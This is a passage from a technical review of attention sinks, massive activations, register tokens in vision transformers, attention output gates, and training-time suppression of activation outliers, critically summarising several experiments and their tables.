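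Wang's test of adding material from other texts to short value vectors supports this. At 124 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.042 with the norm gate and 0.029 with the projection gate, compared with 0.110 for ordinary softmax. The norm-gate model gave the altered vectors 44% of its attention, more than the ungated model's 36%, so its gate must have been blocking some of the added material. When Wang doubled the amount of added material, the loss rose more with the norm gate (4.40) than without it (2.63), probably because the additions made the vectors long enough to open the gate.

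In another control, Wang applied the norm gate to the attention scores, so the weights still summed to one after gating. The gates stayed almost fully open and the loss did not measurably improve. Moving attention between tokens evidently did not help unless the total could also fall below one.

### Released models and longer texts

Most of what is known about gated models in use describes their design. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training methods, explains that a quarter of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use full softmax attention with output gates. It presents the gates as a fix for attention sinks, but its figures of 46.7% and 4.8% come from Qiu and colleagues' experimental models, not from Qwen3.5. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that its per-head gates consistently outperformed fixed sink tokens, but this comparison measured performance, not how many sinks remain.

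*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) measured sinks in a released model, Qwen3.6-27B, in which 16 of 64 layers use full attention. Sinks often disappeared by the next full-attention layer. Of the prompts that developed a sink, only 5 of 27 still had it at that layer in one setting, and 5 of 17 in another. An ordinary language model usually keeps its sink through most of its layers. This comparison does not show what an output gate contributes, because the other 48 layers of Qwen3.6 also differ from those of an ordinary transformer.

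Qiu and colleagues tested models on longer texts. They took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, continued training them on texts of 32,000 tokens, and then extended their range to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which changes the RoPE position encoding. The table gives the models' scores on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks for long texts.

| Text length | No gate | Gate | No gate, with YaRN | Gate, with YaRN |
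|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | not tested | not tested | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | not tested | not tested | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the YaRN extension, the two models performed almost equally at 32,000 tokens, so the sink does not appear to have harmed the ungated model within its training lengths. The large difference appeared only after the extension. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relies on sinks to adjust its attention, and that these sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes. Kiya and colleagues moved the first key to a random position and the sinks survived, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation. However, YaRN changes the encoding of every query and key, so it may be more disruptive. Nobody has yet measured whether YaRN changed the ungated model's sinks.

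Some gated models accept a million tokens, but there are no published measurements of their attention sinks at that length. One is Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card lists 69 layers with linear attention and 24 with gated full attention. SGLang, which makes software for running language models, describes the gate in those 24 layers as an output gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) points out that K3's technical report gives benchmark scores but no figures for attention to the first token.

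Despite the title, the paper's measurements stop at 768 tokens and come from models with about one million parameters. Adding an output gate lowered average attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but the three ungated runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so this is weak evidence that the gate reduced it. After 1,500 training steps the gates had hardly learned to close. Their average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' best model, which makes this a poor test of what closed gates do. It does show that having a gate in the architecture is not enough to remove a sink.

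Rizwan and colleagues also trained the ungated model to predict only the answer at the end of each text. Attention to the first token fell to 4.9%, and the model retrieved answers about as well as before. They conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. The result fits the null-operation account, since training puts less pressure on a head to output nothing at positions where the model makes no prediction. But it does not rule out the architecture as a cause, because the sink may require both softmax attention and an objective that scores predictions at many positions.

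They have published a plan to measure K3 at seven lengths from 4,000 to one million tokens, but have not carried it out. Under the plan, the sink counts as fixed if the first token receives less than 5% of the attention at every length. That limit becomes more lenient as the text gets longer. For the last token of a million-token text, an even share of attention would be one millionth, and 5% is 50,000 times that.

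## Register tokens in vision transformers

A register token leaves softmax unchanged and gives attention heads a sink that is not an image patch. Darcet and colleagues got rid of high-norm patches in image encoders by adding registers. The function of those patches is less clear. They might store information about the whole image, supply a vector that is the same for every image, or absorb attention that a head does not need.

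### What high-norm patches contain

Darcet and colleagues examined the patches with linear probes, linear models trained to predict a property of an image from one token's final vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, a probe identified the exact position of 41.7% of ordinary patches but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. Its average error was 0.79 grid steps for ordinary patches and 5.09 for high-norm ones. Probes also reconstructed the pixels of high-norm patches less accurately, with an error of 25.2 compared with 18.4 for ordinary patches.

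They were much better for identifying what the whole image showed. The table lists the accuracy of classifiers given a single token per image. The class token is an extra input whose final vector normally represents the whole image.

| Images | Class token | High-norm patch | Ordinary patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Aircraft models | 87.3% | 79.1% | 17.1% |
| Car models | 91.5% | 85.2% | 10.8% |
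| Bird species | 91.3% | 84.9% | 18.6% |

A patch of sky contains little information about which aircraft is elsewhere in the image, so the high-norm patches must have gathered information from other patches. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained encoders learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store, process and retrieve global information.

The probes support only part of this, because they show that a linear model can extract the information but not that the encoder's later layers do. Attention adds information from other patches to every token. In a token that has lost its own content, that information would stand out even if nothing used it afterwards.

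High-norm patches occur more often near the edges of images, which Darcet and colleagues attribute to photographers placing their subjects in the centre. In the released DINOv2 model, these patches also formed vertical stripes. The stripes seem to have appeared because the training code shrank a 16 × 16 grid of position vectors to 7 × 7 without smoothing, and they disappeared when the team added it. Which patches the encoder reuses therefore depends on more than redundancy.

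### Training with registers

Darcet and colleagues then retrained three encoders with four registers each. A register starts as a learned vector, passes through every block like any other token, and is discarded at the end. The idea comes from the Memory Transformer, a 2020 language model. In the table, segmentation is a score for labelling every pixel, depth is an error (lower is better), and object discovery is the percentage of images in which LOST located an object.

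| Encoder | ImageNet | Segmentation | Depth | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-III, registers | 84.7% | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP, registers | 78.1% | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2, registers | 84.8% | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4 |

Adding registers removed the high-norm patches from all three models. Object discovery, which depends on smooth patch features, improved greatly, while the other scores changed little. Even with registers, DINOv2 scored below the 61.9 that the older DINO achieves on that task without them. One register was enough to remove the visible specks, though adding more improved ImageNet accuracy further.

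The high norms moved to the registers, and so did the global information. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a classifier given only the register identified 71.1% of aircraft, compared with 73.3% from a high-norm patch in the model without registers. The ordinary patches held about as much local information as before. Darcet and colleagues describe this change as isolating a behaviour that already existed. Their experiment shows that the behaviour does not have to take place in patches, but it can't show whether an encoder could do without it.

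Registers did not improve OpenCLIP's object discovery score, probably because LOST used value vectors for this encoder. In the images that Darcet and colleagues inspected, the high-norm patches were obvious in the keys and queries but invisible in the values, even without registers. The value matrix seems to ignore the direction in which these patches are so large. After normalisation, that direction makes up most of a patch's vector, so its value vector should be short, as a null operation requires.

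### Replacing registers with their averages

If registers store information about the image, an encoder should perform worse without that information. Sun and colleagues tested this in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. At every layer, they replaced each register's hidden state with its average at that layer over 10,000 ImageNet images, so the registers could no longer pass on anything about the image being encoded.

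| DINOv2 with registers | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.9% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Registers fixed at their averages | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 87.0% |

Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that registers act as learned biases. A register with a constant hidden state has a constant key $k'$ and a constant value $v'$ in each head, so the output at position $i$ is

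$$o_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}v_j+e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_k}}\,v'}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}+e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_k}}},$$

where the sums run over the other tokens. The register's effect still varies, because the query determines how much weight it gets. If $v'$ is zero, the register only shrinks the head's output. Otherwise it also adds a multiple of the same vector in every image.

The same formula also describes attention without an extra token, where $k'$ and $v'$ are ordinary learned parameters. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with these explicit biases, alongside a standard one and one with a learned sink token at the start. All three performed equally well, but only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations. A sink token may still develop them because it has to produce suitable keys and values in every layer from one hidden state, using the same matrices that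 process every other token. Registers also develop massive activations. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, all the massive activations were in one of the four registers, and the class token gave that register most of its attention in the last layer.

The averaging test is the most direct evidence against storage, but it covers only ImageNet classification, where the class token can collect the necessary information directly from the patches. Segmentation and depth estimation depend on the patches themselves, and identifying a grey patch as road or sky, for example, might require global information from a register.

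### Adding registers to a finished encoder

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked inside trained encoders for the cause of high-norm patches. In a version of OpenCLIP, the patches appeared immediately after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and the class token attended strongly to them afterwards. Fewer than ten of that block's neurons (the channels of its intermediate vector) had consistently high activations on these patches. These neurons were active at every high-norm patch in an image and nearly inactive elsewhere.

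To find such "register neurons", Jiang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation at all patches with a norm above 75 over many images, then kept the ten neurons with the highest averages. To move a high-norm patch, they copied each register neuron's highest activation to a new position and set it to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen position. The researchers could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons had little effect.

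They then appended a token of zeros to the input and moved the activations there. The resulting "test-time register" requires no training.

| Measure | DINOv2, no registers | DINOv2, trained registers | DINOv2, test-time register | OpenCLIP, no registers | OpenCLIP, test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Segmentation | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
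| Depth | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 | 0.603 | 0.595 |

For DINOv2, the test-time register improved segmentation exactly as much as trained registers did and raised object discovery by about 20 points. Because the test-time register leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, these gains must come from freeing the patches that the activations would have overwritten. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, and only with trained registers, so that gain probably has another source.

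When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons without moving their activity elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. The trained encoder therefore relies on the high-norm token, but that token doesn't have to be an image patch. Because they silenced the neurons only after training, the result doesn't show that an encoder has to learn this dependence.

The test-time register also acquired global information. A classifier given only this token reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as for a high-norm patch and slightly better than the 83.1% for a trained register. The token started empty and was never trained to store anything. Global information may therefore just accumulate in any token that attends to the image and has little content of its own, which makes the probe results weaker evidence that the purpose of these tokens is storage.

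### A reproduction in other architectures

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) checked five claims from Darcet and colleagues' study against a wider range of encoders. They confirmed nearly everything for the largest DINOv2 model, the main focus of the original analysis, but found exceptions in other encoders.

Specks in attention maps are not always high-norm tokens. In the large DINOv2 model, one size below the giant, some patches dominated the class token's attention without an unusual norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms only at the encoder's output, so these patches could have had high norms in earlier layers, as sink tokens in language models do. Still, neither high attention nor a high final norm reliably indicates the other.

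High-norm tokens also appeared in encoders with fewer than 300 million parameters, including small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. The base OpenCLIP model had at least as many as the much larger "huge" model. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* likewise reports them in the small DeiT-III. Darcet and colleagues had observed the size threshold only in DINOv2 and had noted high-norm patches in base-sized versions of the other two, so these results contradict theirs less than they seem to. The smaller DINOv2 models again had no high-norm tokens.

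The third claim was that high-norm tokens occur where neighbouring patches look alike. In the giant DINOv2, they were about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary patches to be in such areas, and DeiT-III and OpenCLIP showed the same tendency. The tendency was weak in Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, and absent in PVT, which progressively merges patches into a coarser grid.

To test the fourth claim, about local and global information, the team repeated the probes. They classed the tokens with the top 2% of norms in each encoder as high-norm, so they could include even the small DINOv2, which has no separate high-norm group. Each cell gives the result for ordinary tokens, then for high-norm tokens.

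| Encoder | Position accuracy | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| Swin, small | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

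The advantage in classification holds for DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III but almost vanishes in Swin and reverses in PVT. The position results are more mixed than Baxevanakis and colleagues' summary that high-norm tokens retain little local information in all the standard encoders. In OpenCLIP, the probe predicted the exact position of high-norm tokens slightly more often than that of ordinary tokens, but its average error was larger. In DeiT-III, it predicted the exact position of high-norm tokens less often, but its average error was smaller. The probe's perfect score on PVT may mean that the model's high-norm tokens preserve position, but a probe would also score 100% if those tokens always occurred in the same place.

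The last claim was that registers remove the specks without reducing accuracy. Only DINOv2 had public versions with registers, and the claim held for them. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.15% to 81.65% in the small model, from 84.33% to 84.71% in the base, from 86.12% to 86.80% in the large and from 86.90% to 87.29% in the giant. These gains apparently don't come from cleaning up patches, because the small and base models had no high-norm patches to remove and gained about as much as the others. This agrees with the test-time results, where moving the activations out of the patches left accuracy unchanged.

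Baxevanakis and colleagues also gave the registers to the classifier along with the class token and the average patch. Accuracy fell slightly in the small and base models and rose by 0.12 points in the large one. The global information in registers seems to duplicate what is in the class token, which would explain why Sun and colleagues could replace that information with an average without hurting performance.

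### Null and broadcast sinks

Fesser and colleagues studied the same tokens through attention, asking what a head adds to the other tokens when it attends to a sink. With some sinks the head adds essentially nothing (a null operation), while with others it adds the same non-zero vector to many tokens. The two kinds look identical in an attention map.

They differ in the values and outputs. If every query gives token $s$ at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, the matrix of head outputs, with one row per query, is

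$$O = a_s v_s^\top + R,$$

where $a_s$ lists the weights on the sink. The remaining weights in each row sum to at most $\epsilon$, so no row of $R$ is longer than $\epsilon V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. If the output is also nearly zero, $v_s$ must be short, which is the bound on a null sink's value from the softmax argument. If $v_s$ has an ordinary length, the first term dominates. Every row of that term is a multiple of $v_s$, so the output matrix is close to rank one. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Singular values of 10, 2 and 1, for example, give 1.05.

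A rank-one update that adds the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. Low rank in a head's output is therefore not evidence that broadcasting damages the encoder's representations.

The team first checked these signatures on artificial tasks. In one, a block with a single head had to leave some tokens unchanged and cancel others. Tokens that needed no change gave 99.3% of their attention to a dedicated token, whose value vector was 125 times shorter than the others. Setting that vector to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary one raised the error to 0.500.

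In the other task, which required broadcasting, a two-layer model had to find one particular token in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every token. When Fesser and colleagues replaced the sink's value in the second layer with that from another sequence, the output changed to match that other sequence. Its error relative to the new correct answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23, which shows that the sink in this model carried specific information.

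Trained image encoders contain both kinds of sink. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the class token is the main sink in early layers and patches take over later. Heads are specialised. In the large DINOv2, some have a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never have one. In the giant DINOv2, null sinks are mostly in early and middle layers, while broadcast sinks are mostly in deeper layers and have outputs close to rank one.

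Fesser and colleagues then swapped values in the trained encoders and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. Null sinks behaved as expected, but broadcast sinks behaved differently from the one in the artificial task. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero had a large effect. Replacing it with the sink's value from a different image, or with the head's average sink value, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary token's value. In the heads they tested, the shared vector is therefore largely the same whatever the image shows. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' averaging test and doesn't depend on classification accuracy. Each swap still caused some change, so a small part of the vector may depend on the image.

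When registers were added to the giant DINOv2 model, they took nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks on patches and the class token. Both kinds of sink remained. Most register sinks had short value vectors and performed null operations, while a smaller group broadcast information to other tokens.

### A gate and a separate path for broadcasting

An output gate can replace null sinks but cannot add a shared vector. Fesser and colleagues therefore built a global pathway to do the broadcasting outside attention. In each layer it forms one weighted average of all tokens and adds it to every token by a learned amount:

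$$g=\sum_j \pi_j W_V\tilde x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i + \gamma_i W_O\, g.$$

Here $\tilde x_j$ is token $j$'s normalised state, the weights $\pi_j$ come from a softmax over tokens, and $\gamma_i$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The average does not belong to any position, so no token can attend to it.

The pathway alone changed little. On the artificial broadcasting task, attention continued to carry the signal, with one token receiving 91% of the attention in the second layer. The team therefore added a penalty on the share of the attention output that all tokens have in common,

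$$\frac{\sum_i\lVert\bar o\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert o_i\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar o$ is the average output. Outputs of (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an average of (3, 0), so the share is 18/20, or 90%. With the penalty, the largest share of attention on any one token fell to 6%, and the error rose only from 0.140 to 0.144. The computation had moved to the pathway.

They then trained four large image encoders (ViT-L) for 50 epochs with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. The segmentation scores on two datasets measure how much the predicted regions overlap with the true ones.

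| Encoder | Null sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The number of sinks is a poor guide to the quality of an encoder. Gating removed the null sinks but greatly increased the number of broadcast sinks. Adding the penalised pathway to the gate cut broadcast sinks by 86%, and the encoder with both had the best segmentation scores. The encoder with the penalised pathway but no gate had the fewest broadcast sinks, yet it performed worst on all three tests.

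These counts cover 368 heads, so even 3.80 sinks per image is only about 1% of them, and the ordinary encoder had hardly any sinks. The fall in null sinks also depends on counting a head as a sink if 90% of queries give half their attention to the same token. When Fesser and colleagues required this of every query, the ordinary encoder had only 0.02 null sinks per image. Broadcast sinks still rose under the stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image.

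The label "broadcast" is doubtful in the gated encoders, though. The count classifies sinks by attention and the length of the sink token's value vector, both of which are computed before the gate. A head whose gate is closed adds nothing to the other tokens, but it would still count as broadcasting if it attended to a token with a value vector of ordinary length. In language models with a sink logit, the first token's value vector returns to normal length once the head has another way to output nothing. The same can happen with a gate, so some of the 3.80 may be null operations. The drop to 0.53 does not settle whether they are, because the penalty applies to the output before the gate and would discourage these null operations too.

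The performance comparison is also confounded, because the two penalised encoders began training with each block's output at full strength, while the other two initially scaled it down by a factor of 10,000. The encoder with a gate, pathway and penalty did about as well as the ordinary one, so full-strength outputs do not necessarily hurt performance, but Fesser and colleagues trained no unpenalised encoder with that setting. They also trained each design only once. The loss of 5.3 points on ImageNet is probably too large to be chance, but the penalty, the starting scale or both could have caused it.

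### Storage, a constant or a place for attention

Fesser and colleagues' larger set of training runs is a better test of what registers add. They trained six designs for 100 epochs, three times each, with and without four registers. Their segmentation scores come from a different procedure and are not comparable with those above.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 0.166 | 0.438 |
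| Registers | 69.3% | 0.187 | 0.499 |
| Gate per channel | 69.5% | 0.186 | 0.480 |
| Gate per channel, registers | 69.4% | 0.200 | 0.522 |
| Gate per head | 69.1% | 0.185 | 0.476 |
| Gate per head, registers | 69.1% | 0.199 | 0.524 |

Adding registers to a gated encoder still raised the VOC12 score by more than 0.04, well beyond the variation between runs. If registers were useful only for absorbing unwanted attention, the gate should have made them redundant. Most sinks on registers may perform null operations, but registers also do something else, at least for segmentation.

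The best-supported explanation is that registers supply a constant vector. Fixing registers at their averages did not reduce classification accuracy, and broadcast sinks add nearly the same vector to every image. The evidence that registers store image information comes mainly from probes, but an empty token that was never trained as a register passed the same kind of probe. However, none of these studies replaced registers with their averages in segmentation, the task on which registers helped even gated encoders. If segmentation got worse with averaged registers, patches would be using image-specific information from them. Training an image encoder with explicit key and value biases would be a stronger test, since biases cannot store anything about an image, but Sun and colleagues trained only GPT-2 that way.

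None of this shows that the constant is necessary. The original DINO and the smaller DINOv2 models have no high-norm patches, and MAE has no massive activations. OpenCLIP lost accuracy when Jiang and colleagues silenced its register neurons because its other weights had come to depend on them during training. An encoder trained without those neurons might have supplied the same constant through its biases or never needed it.

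## Suppressing outliers and sinks during training

Unlike gates, sink logits and registers, suppression during training doesn't give a model another way to do what a sink token did. Researchers keep the attention formula but penalise large values, cap them, or change how the optimiser updates the weights. Suppression therefore tests more directly whether a model needs the large values, but the published results seem to conflict. Capping activations at 100 stopped one model from training at all, but a penalty kept activations in other models to about 20 without apparent harm.

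### Residual sinks

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers help a model rescale its features. (Some of the team also worked on the 2025 gating study.) Much of their evidence concerns outlier features, channels that hold large values at most tokens, which they call residual sinks. A residual sink makes up much of the squared length in RMSNorm's denominator for many tokens, just as an attention sink makes up most of the softmax denominator for many queries.

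Residual sinks can remain when the other anomalies are suppressed. In Qwen3-Next, which has output gates, the largest activation was only 38.5, but channel 1572 was still larger than the other channels at every token. GPT OSS, which uses sink logits, had no massive activations but also kept its residual sinks. Qiu and colleagues, using attention maps averaged over all layers, describe GPT OSS as having no attention sinks on real tokens either. But Wang measured each layer separately and found a substantial share of attention on the first token in six layers, which averaging could easily hide.

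The proposed function follows from the formula for RMSNorm. All channels share one denominator, so a large value in one channel shrinks the others. Let $r$ be the size of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector $h$. If the learned gain for the outlier's channel is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain $g_{\max}$, then

$$\mathrm{rms}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big) \le g_{\max}\sqrt{1-r^2+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

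In one of the team's models, most gains were close to 1, but the gain for the residual sink's channel fell to 0.004. The channel therefore shrinks the others during normalization but contributes almost nothing to the output, much as a sink token receives attention but has a short value vector. For example, in a 2,048-channel vector whose other entries all have size 1, an outlier of 78 accounts for three quarters of the squared length, so normalization halves the other entries.

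Even an outlier that never varies could be useful, because it preserves differences in length between tokens that RMSNorm would otherwise erase. If the ordinary channels of two tokens have lengths of 10 and 20 and neither token has an outlier, RMSNorm gives both the same length. If each token also has an outlier of 100, the lengths of their ordinary channels keep a ratio of about 1 to 1.97 after RMSNorm. Qiu and colleagues call the general effect outlier-driven rescaling and acknowledge that they have not explained why training would need it.

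### Capping activations

To test whether models need outliers, the team trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. In some runs they capped every activation in the residual stream at a fixed size. Each cell in the table below gives the largest activation and the final loss.

| Change | Without output gates | With output gates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000; 1.964 | 2,800; 1.957 |
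| Cap at 1,000 | 1,000; 1.970 | 1,000; 1.958 |
| Cap at 100 | diverged | not reported |
| Cap at 10 | diverged | 10; 1.960 |
| DynamicTanh for RMSNorm | 73; 2.216 | 32; 2.041 |
| Sigmoid for SiLU | 1,300; 1.975 | 800; 1.955 |

Without gates, caps of 10 and 100 made training diverge early. A cap of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and a slightly higher final loss. With gates, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Gates had already reduced the attention sinks and massive activations, so in those models the cap acted mainly on residual sinks. Qiu and colleagues infer that disrupting rescaling in attention causes most of the instability, and that residual sinks also contribute.

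The first inference is much better supported than the second. It is easy to tell a model that trains from one that diverges, but a difference of 0.003 between single runs could be chance. In Wang's comparisons at 350 million parameters, the difference in loss varied by far more than 0.003 between random seeds. Larger models trained for longer may vary less, but Qiu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

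Capping activations is also a crude test of whether a model needs large values. A plain cap passes back no gradient for activations above it, so training gets no signal to reduce them. If capping hurts the model, some of the damage may come from the lost gradient rather than the lost outlier.

The last two rows of the table change the architecture, and each has its own difficulty. DynamicTanh, which works on each channel separately and so cannot rescale one channel based on another, produced a far worse loss than RMSNorm. But without gates it converged only at a learning rate of 0.0005, compared with 0.0043 for the ordinary model. The team reports no ordinary model trained at the lower rate, so the learning rate may account for some of the 0.252 gap in loss. (The paper prints 0.259, which is the gap from the gated model.) DynamicTanh did no harm in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter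 models.

Replacing SiLU with a sigmoid in the feed-forward block limits one of the two factors the block multiplies, so its output can no longer grow with the square of its input. This raised the loss by 0.011 without gates but lowered it by 0.002 with them. The reversal fits the idea that large activations help only when a model has no better way to rescale, although it also comes from just four single runs.

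### Substitutes that keep the rescaling

Qiu and colleagues then looked for ways to keep the rescaling without the large activations. Both of their solutions add learned parameters to the normalisation, so they count as architectural changes. PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned number before normalising:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda\odot h).$$

When PreAffine was added to the gated model, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. In one model with PreAffine, $\lambda$ reached 7.19 for one channel, whose gain after normalisation was only 0.06. An activation of 100 in that channel enters the normalisation as 719, so the outlier has moved from the residual stream into a parameter. If $\lambda$ were the same in every layer, this would only reparameterise the model, since multiplying the channel by $\lambda$ throughout the residual stream would give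 an ordinary model that makes identical predictions.

GatedNorm instead puts a small gate after the normalisation. With $y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$, it computes

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1y)\big)\odot y,$$

where $W_1$ reduces $y$ to 16 numbers and $W_2$ expands them again. The largest activation fell to 430 and the loss to 1.951. The gate adds 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model (the paper prints 2%), and about 5% to the running time.

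The team also tried a single gate for the whole vector instead of one per channel. It reduced the residual sinks about as much, but the loss stayed close to that of the model without GatedNorm. The better loss with per-channel gates therefore seems to come from finer control over the channels. Once the model has a gate, removing the outliers appears to do little to help or hurt prediction.

The difference between moving an outlier and removing the need for it matters at low precision. In mixture-of-experts models with 24.6 billion parameters and gated attention, storing weights and activations in 4 bits lowered the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.71 to 50.89 without further changes, from 52.99 to 49.84 with PreAffine, and from 54.79 to 53.43 with GatedNorm. PreAffine lost the most, probably because the large values still appear inside the normalisation.

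### Penalties on activations

A penalty makes large values costly without forbidding them. In Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, the training loss gains an extra term for the hidden states after each of the model's $L$ layers:

$$\frac{\omega}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\operatorname{mean}\left[\left(\frac{|H_l|}{\tau}\right)^4\right].$$

Here the mean runs over all tokens and channels, $\tau$ is 3, and $\omega$ is 0.01. With these settings, the penalty is very large for massive activations but negligible for moderate ones. In a model with 24 layers and 1,024 channels, reading texts of 1,024 tokens, one activation of 2,600 per text in one layer adds about 224 to a loss that would otherwise be around 3. One activation of 20 adds less than 0.000001.

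Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style language models with an unchanged architecture. The perplexities below are for training in ordinary 16-bit precision.

| Parameters | Largest activation, ordinary | Largest activation, penalty | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 823 | 17 | 20.04 | 18.68 |
| 350M | 24,563 | 19 | 16.77 | 15.18 |
| 774M | 32,361 | 18 | 14.78 | 13.79 |
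| 1.6B | 32,889 | 19 | 13.84 | 12.39 |

The penalty seems to improve perplexity by 7% to 10%. However, the ordinary models with 350 and 774 million parameters appear to have collapsed during training, so their perplexities come from the best checkpoint before the collapse. The comparison shows that the penalty made training more stable in this set-up, but it doesn't show that outliers harm a model that trains well. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, the team trained penalised models only in 8-bit precision, with no ordinary 16-bit model for comparison.

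The image encoders provide a fairer comparison because their ordinary versions trained normally. Across five encoders from the Swin and ViT families, the largest activation ranged from 328 to 6,402 without the penalty and from 22 to 38 with it. ImageNet accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.2 points. In these encoders, at least, good accuracy did not require activations in the hundreds or thousands.

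Liang and colleagues call extreme outliers a data-independent artefact of training. When they fed random noise to a trained Qwen model with half a billion parameters, activations above 1,000 appeared in most layers. Real text fed to an untrained model produced none above 10. In an image encoder, they traced an activation of 880 to a close alignment between the two weight matrices of a feed-forward block, from which they predicted a value of 884. These tests show that the trained weights produce the outliers, but the models learned those weights from data. A model could learn the alignment because sinks are useful and still produce outliers when given noise.

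The main experiments measure activations and predictions, not attention. They therefore leave open whether the penalised models still had attention sinks.

An older kind of penalty targets the shape of the distribution instead of its size. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) used kurtosis for this purpose. For activations with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the excess kurtosis is

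$$\operatorname{mean}\left[\left(\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right)^4\right]-3.$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and about 2,000 for a 2,048-channel vector with a single non-zero entry. Scaling all the activations by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so a model cannot reduce a kurtosis penalty just by shrinking them all equally.

### Changing the optimiser or the weights

If Adam concentrates large values in a few channels because it treats each weight separately, changing that treatment should prevent the concentration. OrthoAdam, an early remedy of this kind from Kaul and colleagues, rotates the gradients, applies Adam, and rotates the resulting step back, so the axes Adam works along no longer match the model's channels. The team combined it with off-by-one softmax, however, so any effect of the combination on sinks could come from the changed attention formula.

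The largest experiment uses Muon, an optimiser that works on whole weight matrices. If a gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon's step is approximately $UV^\top$, so singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become approximately 1. Rotating the gradient rotates the step in the same way, so Muon does not favour any channel over the others.

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared optimisers in Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and only slightly lower, at 1,575, with Muon for everything except the embeddings. When Muon was used for the embeddings as well, it was 361. This suggests that Adam's treatment of the embeddings contributes to the high kurtosis, but not that it is the only cause.

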